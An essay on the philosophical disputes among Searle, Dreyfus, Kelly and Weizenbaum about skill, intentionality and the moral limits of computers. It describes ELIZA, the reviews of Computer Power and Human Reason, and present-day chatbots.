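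In *Limits of phenomenology* (2000), an essay for a volume in Dreyfus's honour, Searle wrote that describing experience is only the first step of a logical analysis. He added that Dreyfus must have had beliefs, desires and intentions when he wrote a passage denying that skilled activity needs them. According to Masís, Dreyfus replied that Searle had described only thoughtful, effortful activities, such as lecturing or writing about philosophy. On that view, writing the passage was deliberate work, so the intentions behind it do not show that a tennis stroke needs any.

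### Kelly's attempt to reconcile them

Kelly thought his two teachers had exaggerated their differences, and he looked for mistakes on both sides. He found a conflict in Searle's account of perception. Searle held that someone sees a truck only if the truck causes the visual experience, and that this requirement is part of what the experience represents. Dreyfus objected that people do not experience the truck as causing their experience of it. Searle sometimes accepted this and concluded that phenomenology can't reveal every part of what a mental state represents.

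But Searle also held that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness, which he called the Connection Principle. Kelly argued that if the requirement about causes is inaccessible to consciousness, then by this principle it cannot be part of what the experience represents. Searle tried to show that people can become aware of the requirement indirectly, by noticing how seeing a yellow car differs from vividly imagining one. Kelly replied that this difference shows only that the person is not causing the experience, not that the car is.

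His solution was to treat the requirement that the truck cause the experience as part of what makes it a case of seeing rather than a hallucination, not as part of how the truck looks. Searle could then keep both his principle and his causal analysis. The change would also give Dreyfus most of what he wanted on perception, because it ties the content of an experience to what the person could be conscious of.

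Kelly used the Chinese Room against Searle's account of money. Searle thought that paper becomes money because people collectively give it that function, and that how money seems to them did not matter. Kelly remembered that French francs looked worthless to him at first, although he knew the exchange rate. He imagined a society in which nothing looks or feels valuable to anyone. Its members agree that two pounds of rice are worth twelve bales of hay, but they do not care whether they get twelve bales or none. They would follow rules about value as Searle in the Room follows rules about Chinese characters, without understanding what the rules are about.

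Kelly disagreed with Dreyfus's view that logical analysis has to distort absorbed action. A painter and a person opening a door may both take account of a doorknob's shape, but the knob also draws the hand of the person opening the door into a particular grip. Kelly thought Dreyfus had dwelt on how vague such experiences are and missed this pull. He thought philosophers would need new concepts to analyse it, but saw no reason why they could not develop them. Kelly's proposal concerns how best to describe absorbed action, so it does not settle whether an unconscious representation of the goal helps to guide the hand.

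More recent criticism has concentrated on how much Dreyfus tried to explain by coping. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* objects to his claim that human understanding rests on coping without language. It argues that to see that a blackboard is badly placed in a lecture room, a person needs language that combines ideas of use and appearance. This claim seems too strong, since someone might just find the blackboard awkward to read. The objection is more persuasive for activities such as promising or refereeing, which people could hardly do without words. It leaves Dreyfus's account of the tennis stroke largely intact.

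### What the dispute explains about their critiques of AI

Searle believed that people have mental representations and denied only that a program could produce them. He could therefore agree with Schank that someone who understands a restaurant story has beliefs about the meal, while denying that SAM had any. Dreyfus had a more basic objection. If diners mostly get through a meal without representing its stages, a script is the wrong model of what they know, regardless of how its symbols get their meaning.

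Expert systems were programs meant to capture a specialist's skill as explicit rules. Searle's case against strong AI did not require them to fail. But Masís goes too far in suggesting that Searle had no objection to the hope behind them, because Searle's Background consists of capacities that are not representations.

Evidence about the brain could also weaken Dreyfus's critique without weakening Searle's. If neuroscientists showed that expert players' brains represent the goal of each stroke and use that representation to guide the arm, Dreyfus would lose much of his reason for thinking that symbolic AI had started from a false picture of skill. Searle already believed that brains produce representations, so the finding would give him no reason to change his mind about programs.

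## Weizenbaum's moral case and Dreyfus's objection to it

Dreyfus and Searle disagreed about what happens in people's minds when they act. Weizenbaum instead came to his critique by watching people confide in a program that he had written and knew to be very simple.

### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA worked by spotting keywords. According to Weizenbaum's description, which Berry quotes, the program scanned a typed sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary. Each keyword came with patterns for taking sentences apart and templates for building replies. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a pattern consisting of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program copied "hate" into a template and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Smithsonian magazine quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that "I am blah" can become "How long have you been blah" whatever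 "blah" means.

ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind, so ELIZA could ask who. If ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum picked this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a therapist says "Tell me about the fishing fleet in San Francisco", the patient doesn't think the therapist is ignorant. Schank's program needed a stored description of restaurants to answer a question about one, but ELIZA could ask the user to say more.

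Weizenbaum wrote openly in a 1962 article that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, he hoped that ELIZA would weaken people's growing attachment to computers. Instead, some users sat at the terminal for hours, and others refused to let him record their conversations because they considered them private. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

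Weizenbaum found the reaction of some psychiatrists worse. *More from point of inflection* (2021) reproduces a passage of his book in which he recalled that a number of them believed DOCTOR could develop into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and his colleagues suggested in 1966 that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must share in the patient's experience of a problem to help with it. He wondered what psychiatrists thought they were doing with their patients if they could mistake a parody of one interviewing technique for the real thing.

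### Judgment, calculation and alien intelligence

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that these reactions were symptoms of a belief that every question has a technical answer. The belief was older than computers, he wrote, but computers strengthened it. He quoted the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that the American officials who ran the Vietnam War "did not judge; they calculated".

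Slides from the University of St Andrews summarise another of Weizenbaum's examples from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but felt that a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum called this instrumental reason, meaning reasoning about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is right. A computer can reason this way, and in that sense can decide things, but he held that choosing is different because it requires judgment about what matters.

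In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated a sentence from his book in which he saw "no way to put a bound" on a computer's intelligence. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a child growing up among people, so its intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs. He also thought every culture rests on unwritten practices that people learn only by living in it.

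In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to an argument with two premises: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, since some human experience does not fit into language. The supposed conclusion is that people should not give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed out that the first premise is hard to apply. Voting, for example, treats people as anonymous units, and nobody wants to change that. The argument also needs a premise that Buchanan did not list, that leaving someone's problem to a machine that doesn't understand it treats that person as less than whole. This is plausible for grief counselling but not for marking a multiple-choice exam.

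### The uses Weizenbaum would rule out

Weizenbaum considered some applications of computers immoral in themselves. One kind amounted to "an attack on life itself", such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers. Another kind replaced a person with a computer in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He included Colby's automated therapy in this second kind and wrote that he rejected it because it was immoral, whether or not it was feasible.

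Weizenbaum asked only for restraint with other applications. If a project had irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, he thought researchers should not pursue it unless it met a pressing need that nothing else could meet. He had in mind speech recognition research, which the Defense Department was funding. He believed the department saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use the results for eavesdropping. In his reply to McCarthy, he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted cables by computer.

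Another of Weizenbaum's reasons for keeping computers away from grave decisions was that nobody understands very large programs. The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. It uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate the problem, since someone may know how the machine works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov. Weizenbaum had written in 1972 that when people defer to such a system, no human is responsible any longer for what it prints, and no one has a basis for challenging it.

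Weizenbaum felt most strongly about the case of judges. John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. McCarthy answered "nothing", and he thought it quite proper for researchers to try to build machines that make judicial decisions. Weizenbaum called such thinking "a monstrous obscenity". He conceded that computers might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

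According to a law review article, *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, the great question of jurisprudence is whether the rule of law is possible rather than the rule of persons, since judges are very good at rationalising the results they want. Someone with that worry might welcome a judge without personal inclinations. Weizenbaum's point about responsibility is a better reply to this than his point about alien intelligence, because a defendant can demand reasons from a human judge and appeal against them, even if the judge is biased.

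### Dreyfus's attack

Dreyfus and Weizenbaum knew each other from MIT. Dreyfus recalled that after his report for RAND came out, his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Weizenbaum disagreed with the report but ate with him. He later said he did so openly, to make it plain that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being".

*Judging Computation* lists Dreyfus among the writers whose ideas Weizenbaum acknowledged in the book. But Weizenbaum also complained there that Dreyfus had addressed only the technical question of what computers can and cannot do. Weizenbaum thought people would need to consider the computer's place in human life even if it could imitate them in every respect. In his 1979 introduction, Dreyfus called the book "otherwise eloquent" but argued that Weizenbaum had conceded the technical question without noticing that this weakened his own case.

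Dreyfus concentrated on a sentence that Weizenbaum had discussed, "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?" Weizenbaum argued that a computer cannot understand loneliness, so it cannot fully understand these words when they express "a shy young man's desperate longing for love". But he allowed that Schank's methods might produce a structure corresponding to the meaning of the sentence. Dreyfus remarked that AI researchers would readily agree that a computer cannot understand the longing. He was concerned with Weizenbaum's concession about the meaning.

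In Dreyfus's view, Weizenbaum's moral case splits understanding into a formal meaning that a machine can handle and an empathic wisdom that only people have. He thought AI researchers made the same split, and that it went back to Plato's separation of the rational soul from the body. He also found it in an episode of *Star Trek*. A wise statesman named Landru programs a computer to run a society, but he can give it only his intelligence and not his wisdom, and the computer creates a rational hell. Nobody in the story wonders how a computer without Landru's skills and concerns could have understood everyday situations well enough to run a society.

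Dreyfus denied that the lower layer exists on its own, because "all meaningful discourse must take place in a shared context of concerns". If the woman answers the dinner invitation by saying that she has an early train tomorrow, she hasn't literally answered the question. The young man understands her reply as a refusal, perhaps a kind one, because he knows what it is to be tired and to want to spare someone's feelings. Without such knowledge, he couldn't tell whether he is having dinner with her. If Dreyfus is right, even ordinary conversation depends on the concerns that Weizenbaum reserved for wisdom, and a machine without them would fail at ordinary conversation first.

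Dreyfus found it ironic that Weizenbaum had recognized earlier than anyone else in AI that the meaning of language depends on context. In 1968 Weizenbaum wrote that in real conversation "global context assigns meaning to what is being said". Yet by 1976 he granted that engineers could build a system to interview psychiatric outpatients and write up their profiles, with charts and commentary. He also drew on research about the two halves of the brain, assigning language to a logical left half and holistic thinking to the right. Dreyfus objected that this again treated language as logic without context.

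Dreyfus wrote that these admissions left Weizenbaum with just a "moralistic position", the claim that only people should attempt certain acts of thought, however intelligent machines become. Weizenbaum advised against giving computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knows how to make them wise. Dreyfus dismissed this advice as a "high-minded platitude".

Dreyfus qualified this charge in a long endnote, where he admitted that Weizenbaum also had a strong argument in principle, that human intelligence depends on people's humanity in almost everything except a few formal problems. Dreyfus thought this contradicted the moral argument, and he disliked the idea of alien intelligence that came with it. He argued that people call bees and bats intelligent because they seek food and protect their young as people do. He saw no reason to call a device intelligent if it shared none of our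 concerns.

### How far the attack succeeds

Calling a position moralistic does not refute it. Someone can object to machine therapists or judges while admitting that they would do well, just as laws against buying votes do not assume that paid voters would pick worse candidates. Dreyfus was right that Weizenbaum could not identify a limit to what computers may eventually be able to do. But Weizenbaum was trying to limit what people should use them for, as he made explicit in rejecting Colby's proposal, and that kind of limit would still apply however much the machines improved.

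However, much of what Weizenbaum wrote appeals to something that machines lack. The advice that Dreyfus called a platitude contains the word "now" twice, and that reason for the rule would disappear if engineers learned to make computers wise. The argument from alien intelligence is stronger, because more computing power would not give a machine a human childhood. But Weizenbaum still needed to show that the missing childhood matters for the particular task. It probably matters more in a child custody dispute than in a dispute over a parking fine.

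Language models converse without a body or needs, which makes the concession that Dreyfus attacked look more sensible than it did in 1979. Weizenbaum was still wrong about how such systems would be built, since they did not grow out of Schank's methods. They are a fair example of what he meant by an alien intelligence, because they can discuss loneliness at length without having grown up among people. If Weizenbaum had followed Dreyfus's advice and rested his case against AI on what everyday talk requires, his argument would be weaker today.

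Searle, like Weizenbaum, separated how well a program performs from whether it understands, but he drew no conclusion about how computers should be used. Someone who accepts the Chinese Room argument can consistently want a computer to hear court cases because they think good verdicts matter more than having a judge who understands. Weizenbaum's rule about courts requires a further moral premise that Searle's argument does not supply.

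### The reviews and Weizenbaum's reply

Several AI researchers reviewed the book in 1976, and most of them were angry. Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, thought it raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against people in the field. McCarthy attributed its views to "new left" ideology and hinted that a fight over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum answered that these tactics were indecent.

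Behind the insults, McCarthy and Weizenbaum had a real disagreement about machine psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He compared therapy with surgery. Surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient in order to cut, but he thought they should still keep a sense of the patient as a whole person. He also thought nobody should ever encourage patients to see themselves as objects, which he feared therapy by computer would necessarily do.

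The lobotomy comparison shows that a cure can do too much harm to justify its use, but not that therapy by computer would. Lobotomy left injuries that anyone could observe, whereas Weizenbaum offered no evidence that people who confide in a program come to think of themselves as things. Researchers could test this psychological claim.

McCarthy also worried about who would enforce Weizenbaum's morality. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do, and McCarthy thought this left an opening for a priesthood. This baffled Weizenbaum, who had meant that no one needs moral experts. Weizenbaum asked scientists to refuse work when an "inner voice" told them it was wrong. Buchanan put the difficulty better than McCarthy when he pointed out that other people cannot hear a scientist's inner voice, so knowing that the scientist has consulted it makes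 the public no safer.

Buchanan thought the rule about unforeseeable side effects would apply to nearly all research on energy, transport or communication. He was most troubled by a passage on genetic engineering in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to justify stopping such work. Buchanan argued that the public cannot make informed decisions if scientists refuse to give reasons. The criticism is fair, and Weizenbaum continued to think this way. In a later conversation, published in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he spoke of "a living truth that cannot be put into words".

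Lederberg (1976), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked with AI researchers, was more sympathetic. He accepted that compassion and judgment need a lifetime's experience of being human, and he thought this was enough to keep many tasks for people. But he complained that Weizenbaum alternated between belittling AI and fearing it. For example, Weizenbaum doubted that machines would ever interpret speech, but also warned against what governments would do with machines that could. Lederberg added that such machines might free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words.

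Lederberg also questioned the link between a mechanical view of people and cruelty. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany at thirteen, and Lederberg thought this experience influenced his argument. He pointed out that the Nazis believed in a special life force, which they thought one people had more of than others, and did not regard human beings as machines.

Lederberg, Buchanan and McCarthy all thought Weizenbaum was predicting that computers would fall short of human thought. He protested that he had set no limit on computers' reasoning and had warned against arguing from present ignorance. If three well-informed readers made the same mistake, the book must have been easy to misread on this point. In September 1976 Weizenbaum told Buchanan that Lederberg had revised his review, partly in response to his comments, but that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his.

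### Chatbots and computer prescriptions

Weizenbaum noticed that his program's users read more understanding into the computer's words than was there, a habit now called the "ELIZA effect". Berry thinks that systems such as ChatGPT have the same effect, which would mean that the reaction of Weizenbaum's secretary was not unusual.

The effect alone does not show the harm Weizenbaum feared, a change in how people see themselves. To test for that change, researchers would have to follow users over time and ask them about it. Even a finding that chatbots relieve loneliness would not have satisfied him, since he didn't accept feeling better as proof of a cure.

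A program that could prescribe acne treatment, but only from a short list of creams, would be a milder case. Picking a cream from such a list is close to calculation and calls for little of the respect and love that Weizenbaum wanted to protect. He had complained that doctors were becoming "mere conduits between their patients and the major drug manufacturers", and a doctor who works like that is already doing a job fit for a machine.

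Weizenbaum's point about responsibility would apply more directly. If doctors checked only a small sample of the program's prescriptions, most patients would receive one that no doctor had looked at. Good results would show that the program chooses safely from its list, but a patient who reacted badly to a cream could not learn from them which person had decided to prescribe it.
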